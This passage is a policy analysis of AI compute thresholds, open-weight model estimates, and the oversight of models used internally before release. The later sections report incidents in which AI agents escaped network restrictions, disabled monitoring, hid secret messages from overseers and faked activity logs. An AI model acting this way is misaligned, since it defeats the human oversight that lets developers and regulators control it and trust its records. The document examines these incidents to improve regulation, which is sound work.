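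A spending test would also miss more developers as AI becomes cheaper to build. If the cost of training a given model fell by three-quarters, a laboratory could do for $500 million what now takes $2 billion, and stay out of the middle tier. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds every two years and account for such efficiency gains, but under the July text could only raise the thresholds.

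## How well training compute picks out the models that need scrutiny

The audit duty in Illinois and the spending test in the FRONTIER Act apply only to companies that have started a training run above 10^26 operations. If a model that needs scrutiny falls below a compute threshold, its developer may never face the duties tied to that threshold.

### Why compute became the first filter

Heim and Koessler based their case on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, or prediction error. More compute lowers the loss, and models with lower loss can usually do more. A more capable model is more dangerous, because criminals can do more with it and more people will come to rely on it. Compute is also fairly hard to game, because a smaller run with the same design and training method produces a weaker model.

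A compute threshold was meant to show regulators which models to test and to make developers spend money on finding out how risky their models are. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, but should drop them if they prove unnecessary.

Training compute predicts a model's loss better than it predicts the model's capabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. But that kind of scoring often suits the danger being assessed, since a cyberattack either succeeds or fails.

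The link between capability and danger is even weaker. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues cite a drug-discovery model that proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours on an in-house server. No general compute threshold would select a model like that. Heim and Koessler leave the dangers of models trained with little compute partly to other regulation.

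As algorithms improve, developers can also train more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports an estimate that these improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched a year from now with about 4 × 10^25.

### Four open-weight models

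Chinese developers publish enough about some of their open-weight models for outsiders to estimate the training compute. Each estimate below is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. The figures come from the technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and from the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
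|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Probably, with later training | No |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Almost certainly | Almost certainly not |

Before post-training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is only 3% below the EU threshold, and the Commission also counts post-training. In that stage, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them, which very probably took the total over the threshold. The rule of thumb also tends to underestimate compute slightly. But the Commission accepts any method that a provider judges accurate to within 30%, so two people could honestly place this model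 on different sides of the threshold.

The table assumes that Kimi K3 was trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption. K3 would pass 10^25 FLOP at 16 trillion tokens, barely more than Moonshot used for K2 a year earlier, but would need 160 trillion to pass 10^26. Its post-training was extensive. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models and created 51.2 million isolated test environments across training and evaluation. Even if all this took as much compute as pre-training, the total would be about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

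All four models are, or were, nearly as capable as the best closed ones. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leaders in reasoning by three to six months. K3, released in July 2026, was roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind its Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to early assessments reported by The Decoder. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranked K3 second to Fable 5 on a test of office work by AI agents.

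How far open models lag depends on the test. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months in overall capability between January and May 2026. Later in the year it reports a lag of about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that V4-Pro trailed by only 2.2 months on a general index. Such figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are harder to train for.

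The EU threshold would therefore have selected K3 and probably V4-Pro. The thresholds in California, New York and Illinois would have selected none of the four, whatever their developers' revenue. (Whether a Chinese company would comply is a separate problem.)

Supporters of a high threshold could say that this is how it should work. If a closed model reached the same level months ago, somebody has probably tested what a model of that level can do, and defenders have had time to prepare. This is a good reason to look at the newest closed models first, but not to ignore the others. A company can block abusive users of a closed model or withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights. Open-weight models may also have weaker safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai,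 allowed it to help develop cyber exploits.

V4-Flash is the clearest example of a model that the compute threshold misses. DeepSeek trained it with about a quarter of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Yet DeepSeek found that the model, at its highest effort setting, was comparable to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks, though weaker on factual knowledge and on the hardest tasks for agents.

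Compute still seems a good guide to which of one company's models is stronger, but it is a worse guide when a regulator compares different companies, or models from different years. A fixed legal threshold requires both comparisons. K3 has led some commentators to doubt that computing power determines capability at all. Its developer, Moonshot AI, has about 300 employees and far less computing power than its American rivals. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), two companies similar to Moonshot, did combined. But on the estimates above, K3 took about seven times as much compute as K2, and its technical report argues that open developers have neglected larger pre-training runs. Moonshot also says that K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each operation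 as K2's did, which is almost exactly what a doubling every nine months would produce over the year between them.

### Forecasts and actual counts

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each threshold by first projecting the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

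Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. These are not forecasts of how many models the law will cover, because some developers won't offer their models in Europe and companies that heavily modify someone else's model could add to the number.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between the last two dates would give roughly 115 at the end of 2028, which is well within Kumar and Manning's interval. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Epoch's scenarios for the start of 2027 range from about 10 models if investment is weaker than expected to about 80 if it booms.

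A reliable public count for 2026 is hard to find, so it is unclear which scenario came true. Epoch AI lists 33 models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, but the list reaches only to about mid-2025. It gives numerical estimates above 10^26 for two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch could not rule out higher figures.

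Even those older counts are uncertain. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers disclose too little, it often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly placed it above the EU threshold. A regulator relying on outside estimates would start some inquiries by mistake and miss some models that should have prompted one. The Commission's list of systemic-risk models, if it were complete and public, would be a much better basis for a count.

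### Letting the threshold move

Kumar and Manning's alternative, a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would give a regulator a steadier but still uncertain workload. Their median estimate is 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35, so a regulator could still face twice the expected work.

The greater problem is that the threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable by excluding the models whose developers use compute most efficiently. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A threshold at a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25, would be above even the generous estimate for K3. The threshold would rise whenever a rich company trained a larger model, although K3 would be no safer than before.

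Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, because they make smaller runs more capable. They see reason to raise it if evidence shows that models just above it are harmless, or if it catches a growing number of small companies. They would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. The higher threshold would spare the AI Office a lot of work, but it would also remove K3 from the upper tier unless the Commission designated it.

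Much of this conflict comes from using one threshold for two purposes. Legislators could keep a low, fixed threshold for a short filing and use a higher one that changes over time for expensive duties such as yearly audits. A regulator would still hear about a model like K3 and could decide whether it needed more scrutiny.

### Deciding what to count

A compute threshold also depends on a set of accounting rules. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposed seven principles for them:

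1. Count everything the developer spends on the project, including creating data, training teacher models and developing versions it later abandons.
2. Leave out the compute behind free, publicly available resources that others made.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
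6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly.

The most contentious question is which computation to count toward a model's total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would leave out abandoned versions, and the Commission excludes failed experiments and the training of larger teacher models. Casper and colleagues think that narrow counts make capable models look misleadingly cheap. They cite DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding its teacher model, R1. But DeepSeek had built R1 on top of V3, so anyone making a full count would have to decide which model's total should include the work they shared.

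Counting everything also makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the law will cover it, because it can plan its main training run but not its failed ones. Heim and Koessler's narrower count covers only pre-training. They pointed out that fine-tuning then added little compute, that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and that re-measuring a model after every fine-tuning would be impractical. But leaving out later training makes less sense now that developers put so much compute into reinforcement learning. The Commission's approach falls between the two and includes later training. It seems the most workable of the three, although excluding larger teacher models favors distilled models.

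Regulators may want to make an exception to the principle on public resources and count a component that the developer itself openly released within, say, the previous six months. The principle on safety work needs policing too, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests might also make it more useful. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each exemption in its itemised report. Separate cost and compute thresholds help because a developer can spend heavily on data written by people, which takes no compute, or cheaply generate data with a model, which takes a lot.

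### Two firms and one model

Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second, unrelated firm trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither firm used 10^26.

In the EU, the first firm already has systemic-risk duties because its model is well above 10^25. The second firm has used more than a third of the original compute (about 2.7 × 10^25), so under the Commission's indicative test it counts as the provider of a new systemic-risk model.

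The position in California and New York is less clear, because two parts of the shared definitions support different answers. A frontier model's computing power includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, which would put the finished model over the threshold. But whether someone is a frontier developer appears to depend on how much computing power they have used or intend to use themselves, and the second firm has used only 3 × 10^25. On that reading, neither firm has any duties, even though a frontier model exists. A court or regulator could instead read the two definitions together and attribute the original run to the second firm, which would fit the laws' purpose better.

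| Rule | Compute attributed to the second firm | Is the second firm covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 3 × 10^25, compared with a third of the original | Yes |
| California and New York, definitions read together | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| California and New York, own use only | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Casper and colleagues, free public model | 3 × 10^25 | Not at a 10^26 threshold |
| Casper and colleagues, formal partnership | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

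Under California's vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. That rule would not have settled this case, because the first firm's model was below the main threshold and so was not covered. The legislatures could remove the doubt by stating whose computing counts when one company builds on another's work.

Even then, some important modifications would fall outside the rules. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Anyone who achieved such a gain using 1% of the original compute would be far below the EU's threshold of one-third of that compute.

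Two versions of Z.ai's GLM show how much a model can change without new pre-training. GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). By October it was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills. In a separate test, Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.2 may have been able to do some of this too, but a regulator that examined it in June and then waited for a new pre-training run would have missed GLM-5.3. Because Z.ai modified its own model, the Commission's rules would at least have required it to update its documents, if the model was on the European market and not exempt as open source. If another company had made the same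 changes, its duties would have depended on how much compute it used.

### Computing when the model runs

Training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses to answer a question. Many models now give better answers if they write out a longer chain of reasoning or try several times and choose the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU Act, the rescinded American order and British plans, and found that none of them tied duties to this computation. It suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train into a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or try repeatedly. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but V4-Flash's results at high effort also support the idea.

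Producing one answer takes far less computation than training. V4-Flash uses roughly 26 billion operations per token, counting two per active parameter and ignoring the extra computation needed for long texts. An answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take 2.6 × 10^15 operations, about a billionth of what DeepSeek used for pre-training. So adding a user's longest answer to the training total would not change whether the model passed the threshold.

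The total compute used to answer users of a widely used system can be several orders of magnitude greater than its training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, but this total mostly measures how popular the model is. Popularity matters for some risks, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. But a rarely used model can still be dangerous if its few users attack people with it.

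A more practical rule would keep the threshold and require developers to test models with as much run-time computing and as good a set of tools as a determined user could afford. A model that seems harmless when it answers immediately may be harmful when it works on a problem for hours. Cloud companies could also monitor the models they host for worrying uses. Ansari acknowledges that these controls are much less effective when people run the weights on their own machines.

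### Checking the figures

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates several ways to check the compute figures that developers report, which no government yet verifies independently.

Billing records are the easiest to use now. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power they draw. At the speed used for the earlier cost estimates, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.7 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so it produces a large invoice. But the customer might have used some of the billed hours to serve a model to the public or to run experiments, so an invoice gives only an upper limit on training compute. It also doesn't cover chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere.

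Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing work. In one set of tests, classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from weather simulation, and nobody has published figures on how often it would raise a false alarm.

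The chips themselves could count operations. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they are meant for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. A secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so it would come too late for any audit in the next few years.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can check part of the developer's compute figure by counting the active parameters, which takes no special hardware, but outsiders still have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose would make that number easier to check, because an auditor could compare each stage of training with its data, chip-hours and payments. Auditors could do this for the few models close to a threshold, where the result changes the developer's duties,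 and skip the many that are clearly above or below it.

### Capability tests as a second filter

Tests of what a model can do are a more direct guide to danger than compute, and governments already run some. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models. CAISI also judged its cyber skills to be on par with those of Opus 4.6. The similar results suggest that the tests measure something real, at least for cyberattacks. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, so such tests can identify a worrying model without ranking it as the most dangerous.

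Tests can't replace compute as the first filter, since they can't begin until a model is trained and a full evaluation needs scarce specialists. The results can also go out of date quickly, as they did for GLM-5.2 when Z.ai released its successor within months. Public benchmarks cost little to run, but developers can train for them, and a company that wanted to stay in a lower tier could submit weak results. That last risk is smaller for models a company wants to sell, since poor scores put customers off.

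A regulator could combine the two with little effort by adapting Epoch's search for models above 10^25 FLOP. To find lesser-known models, Epoch's researchers looked through public leaderboards for any that scored as well as the weaker models already known to be above the threshold. They did this to estimate compute, but the same search could find capable models whatever their compute. V4-Flash would probably turn up, despite being far below the EU threshold. A high score would give officials a reason to ask the developer for its safety tests, and to run their own if the response was poor, but it would not prove that the model was dangerous or put it in the upper tier.

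The regulator could then spend its evaluators' time on models that either used very large amounts of compute or scored unusually well for the compute they used. In the EU, the Commission could act on the results through its existing power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. The American state laws give officials in California and New York no equivalent power. If they found another V4-Flash, they could publish a warning but could not use those laws to make its developer do anything.

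## Models used inside a company before release

A regulator searching public leaderboards can find only models that outsiders can use. A developer may train a stronger model, test it for months and use it in its own research without offering it to anyone else. A record-keeping duty that begins at release would not cover that model, even if its training took ten times as much compute as the threshold, so the event that triggers the duty matters as much as the threshold.

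Leading developers already use unreleased models internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic staff relied heavily on an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and data generation. In November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control models more powerful than their public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that kept a model internal for safety reasons would also avoid every duty tied to release.

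Models can do harm inside a company before release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's safety policy, notes that OpenAI employees can give an internal model access to the internet, Slack messages, code and company infrastructure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared during limited internal use after earlier tests had missed them. The company paused access to the model, added monitoring and then let some staff use it again. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

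### The September pause

On September 20, 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reported that the automatic cut-off failed and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1.

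OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk was acceptable. The argument depended on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. Writing this assumption down didn't prevent the incident, but it gave OpenAI a clear reason to stop other runs once the assumption proved false.

OpenAI set out its new precautions in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out of containment. Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt, according to IT之家. The system does not shorten the time people take to give that order.

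### Which records the law required

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force that September. New York's act, which uses California's definitions, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count. Employees are not third parties in the ordinary sense, so what OpenAI calls "internal deployment" is not deployment under these laws.

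The laws count affiliates' revenue as part of the developer's, but New York's text doesn't make clear whether an affiliate is a third party. If it isn't, a laboratory could supply a model to thousands of employees across a large technology group without publishing a transparency report.

For a large frontier developer in California or New York, the duties work out as follows.

| Event | Record the developer must produce about the model |
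|---|---|
| Training starts | None, though its general safety framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights |
| Staff start using the model | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| The model escapes control but hurts nobody | An incident report only if the model also deceived the developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk |
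| Customers get access | A public transparency report, with summaries of the risk assessments |

The quarterly summary is the only regular filing that covers unreleased models, and its value depends on what the developer chooses to assess. A large developer can't ignore the subject, because it must have a framework that describes how it manages internal risk, and it must follow that framework. But it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess that risk. The summary also covers only catastrophic risk, so a developer could reasonably leave out a model that briefly reached the internet and did no harm.

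Another weakness is that the state may not learn about a model for three months if staff start using it the day after the company files a summary. By then, the model could have written much of the code for its successor.

An earlier version of California's bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. Amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California State Assembly. Officials can still use the summaries to choose what to examine, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the weaknesses behind the September incident.

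Developers below the revenue threshold don't have to file these summaries, and a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research may well fall below that threshold.

The EU's duties apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there for use or distribution in the course of business. One of the AI Act's recitals would exempt models used only for internal processes, but not systemic-risk models, provided that these processes are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The recital also excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. The status of a frontier model that writes code for its successor is unclear, because it is arguably both a systemic-risk model and one used solely for research and development.

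If a developer plans to sell a model in Europe, the two-week notification should reach the Commission at about the time training starts. It is doubtful whether a company must notify the Commission of a model it will only use internally, since the Act defines a provider partly by whether it supplies a model to others. The abandoned American proposal of 2024 avoided this gap by tying reports to planned training.

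### What counts as an incident

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Goyal and colleagues cite Mission Local's article when they write that an incident did not trigger California's mandatory reporting. They mean the July attack, not the September incident.

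Snow's conclusion is open to question. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations, which KQED said covered OpenAI's test, applies only to evaluations designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. In late August, after the hearing, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk.

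The case for a mandatory report is weaker for the September incident. OpenAI mentions no injuries in its account, and a model can get around a network restriction without deceiving anyone. OpenAI probably didn't have to report the incident, even if the model was above the compute threshold.

The public learned of both incidents because OpenAI disclosed them. KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can tell how many other incidents developers have not disclosed. California also doesn't require companies to report a serious danger that falls short of an incident, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

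OpenAI's voluntary disclosure rule, announced on September 16, is much broader than the law. It covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development onwards, even if they cause no harm (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases can take longer. A company that can publish a report within 12 business days should also be able to send the state a confidential one in that time.

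But the company still decides which cases qualify. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reported that OpenAI officials knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said it hadn't considered the episode a security incident. A legal duty with a similarly broad definition would give companies less discretion to withhold such cases.

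A broad definition could also send officials too many trivial reports, as the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash transactions has done. The state could ask companies to report promptly whenever a model reaches a system it was not authorised to use, and to give only a yearly total of lesser incidents. OpenAI itself asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

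### Reviews before internal use

OpenAI now separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, with oversight from a board committee. The review before internal deployment comes at about the right time for a regulator, because the model is trained and can be tested but doesn't yet have wide access to the company's systems.

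OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines cover only that stage of training, not internal or external deployment. The guidelines also recommend storing transcripts of agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter. After an incident in which agents faked their logs, such transcripts would be among the most useful records an auditor could have.

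State law requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally, though neither "extensively" nor the standard of review has a fixed meaning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that may go beyond them. For models with the most dangerous level of capability, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". The state may find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the *Preparedness Framework*, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply.

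A company's own review can go wrong the same way its safety case did in September. Legislators could require the developer to send the state a one-page notice when a model passes the review, listing the model's training compute, the tests run on it and the systems it will be able to access. Officials would then know which reviews to check.

### Evaluators inside the company

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside assessors that will concentrate on models in training and internal use. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and test, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

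These terms are better than those for the Hugging Face investigation. METR's team could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The team also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. It had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a person's.

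OpenAI still controls much of what the new assessors can see. It can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual-property reasons and choose which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

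Some of the publication rules are fairly good. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, and a regulator would then know where to look.

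The arrangement is voluntary, however, and assessors have no duty to tell the state what they find. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they do. Extending the law's whistleblower protection to them would impose little burden.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes evaluators inside laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to internal use, so a company couldn't avoid it by never releasing the model.

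A waiting period would give evaluators some time to work, but not much. Apollo's pilot will take four months, so a team with 60 days would have to ask fewer questions or already know the company's systems well. The government would also need notice that the waiting period had begun, and it would need notice of planned training runs to block one before it starts.

"Much stronger" would be difficult to define. Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, according to Axios. The waiting period might therefore not apply to Model 2, even though Anthropic already uses it to write code and generate data. A developer could also avoid the waiting period by building a series of slightly better models, much as a bank customer might split a cash deposit to stay below a reporting threshold.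 Comparing each new model with the last one that completed the waiting period would prevent this.

### What companies want to keep secret

Companies have real reasons to limit what they hand over. Goyal and colleagues explain that access to a model can expose trade secrets and personal data. Even someone who can only send queries may be able to extract training data, train a copy or find ways around the safeguards. Incident reports may also reveal security flaws that agents found in other companies' software. Altman has said those companies should decide whether to disclose the flaws.

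These are stronger reasons for controlling who reads a record than for not creating one. New York must restrict internal-use reports to authorised staff and take precautions against unauthorised access, and the act exempts incident reports from public-records requests. But the state's office may pass reports to other agencies, so a developer can't be sure how many people will read them. Officials could reduce the risk by collecting only a short notice and examining the detailed tests on the company's premises.

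The notice would contain no weights or training code, so a thief would learn little from it except that a stronger model existed. That information can be valuable to rivals, but Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the same about Model 2.
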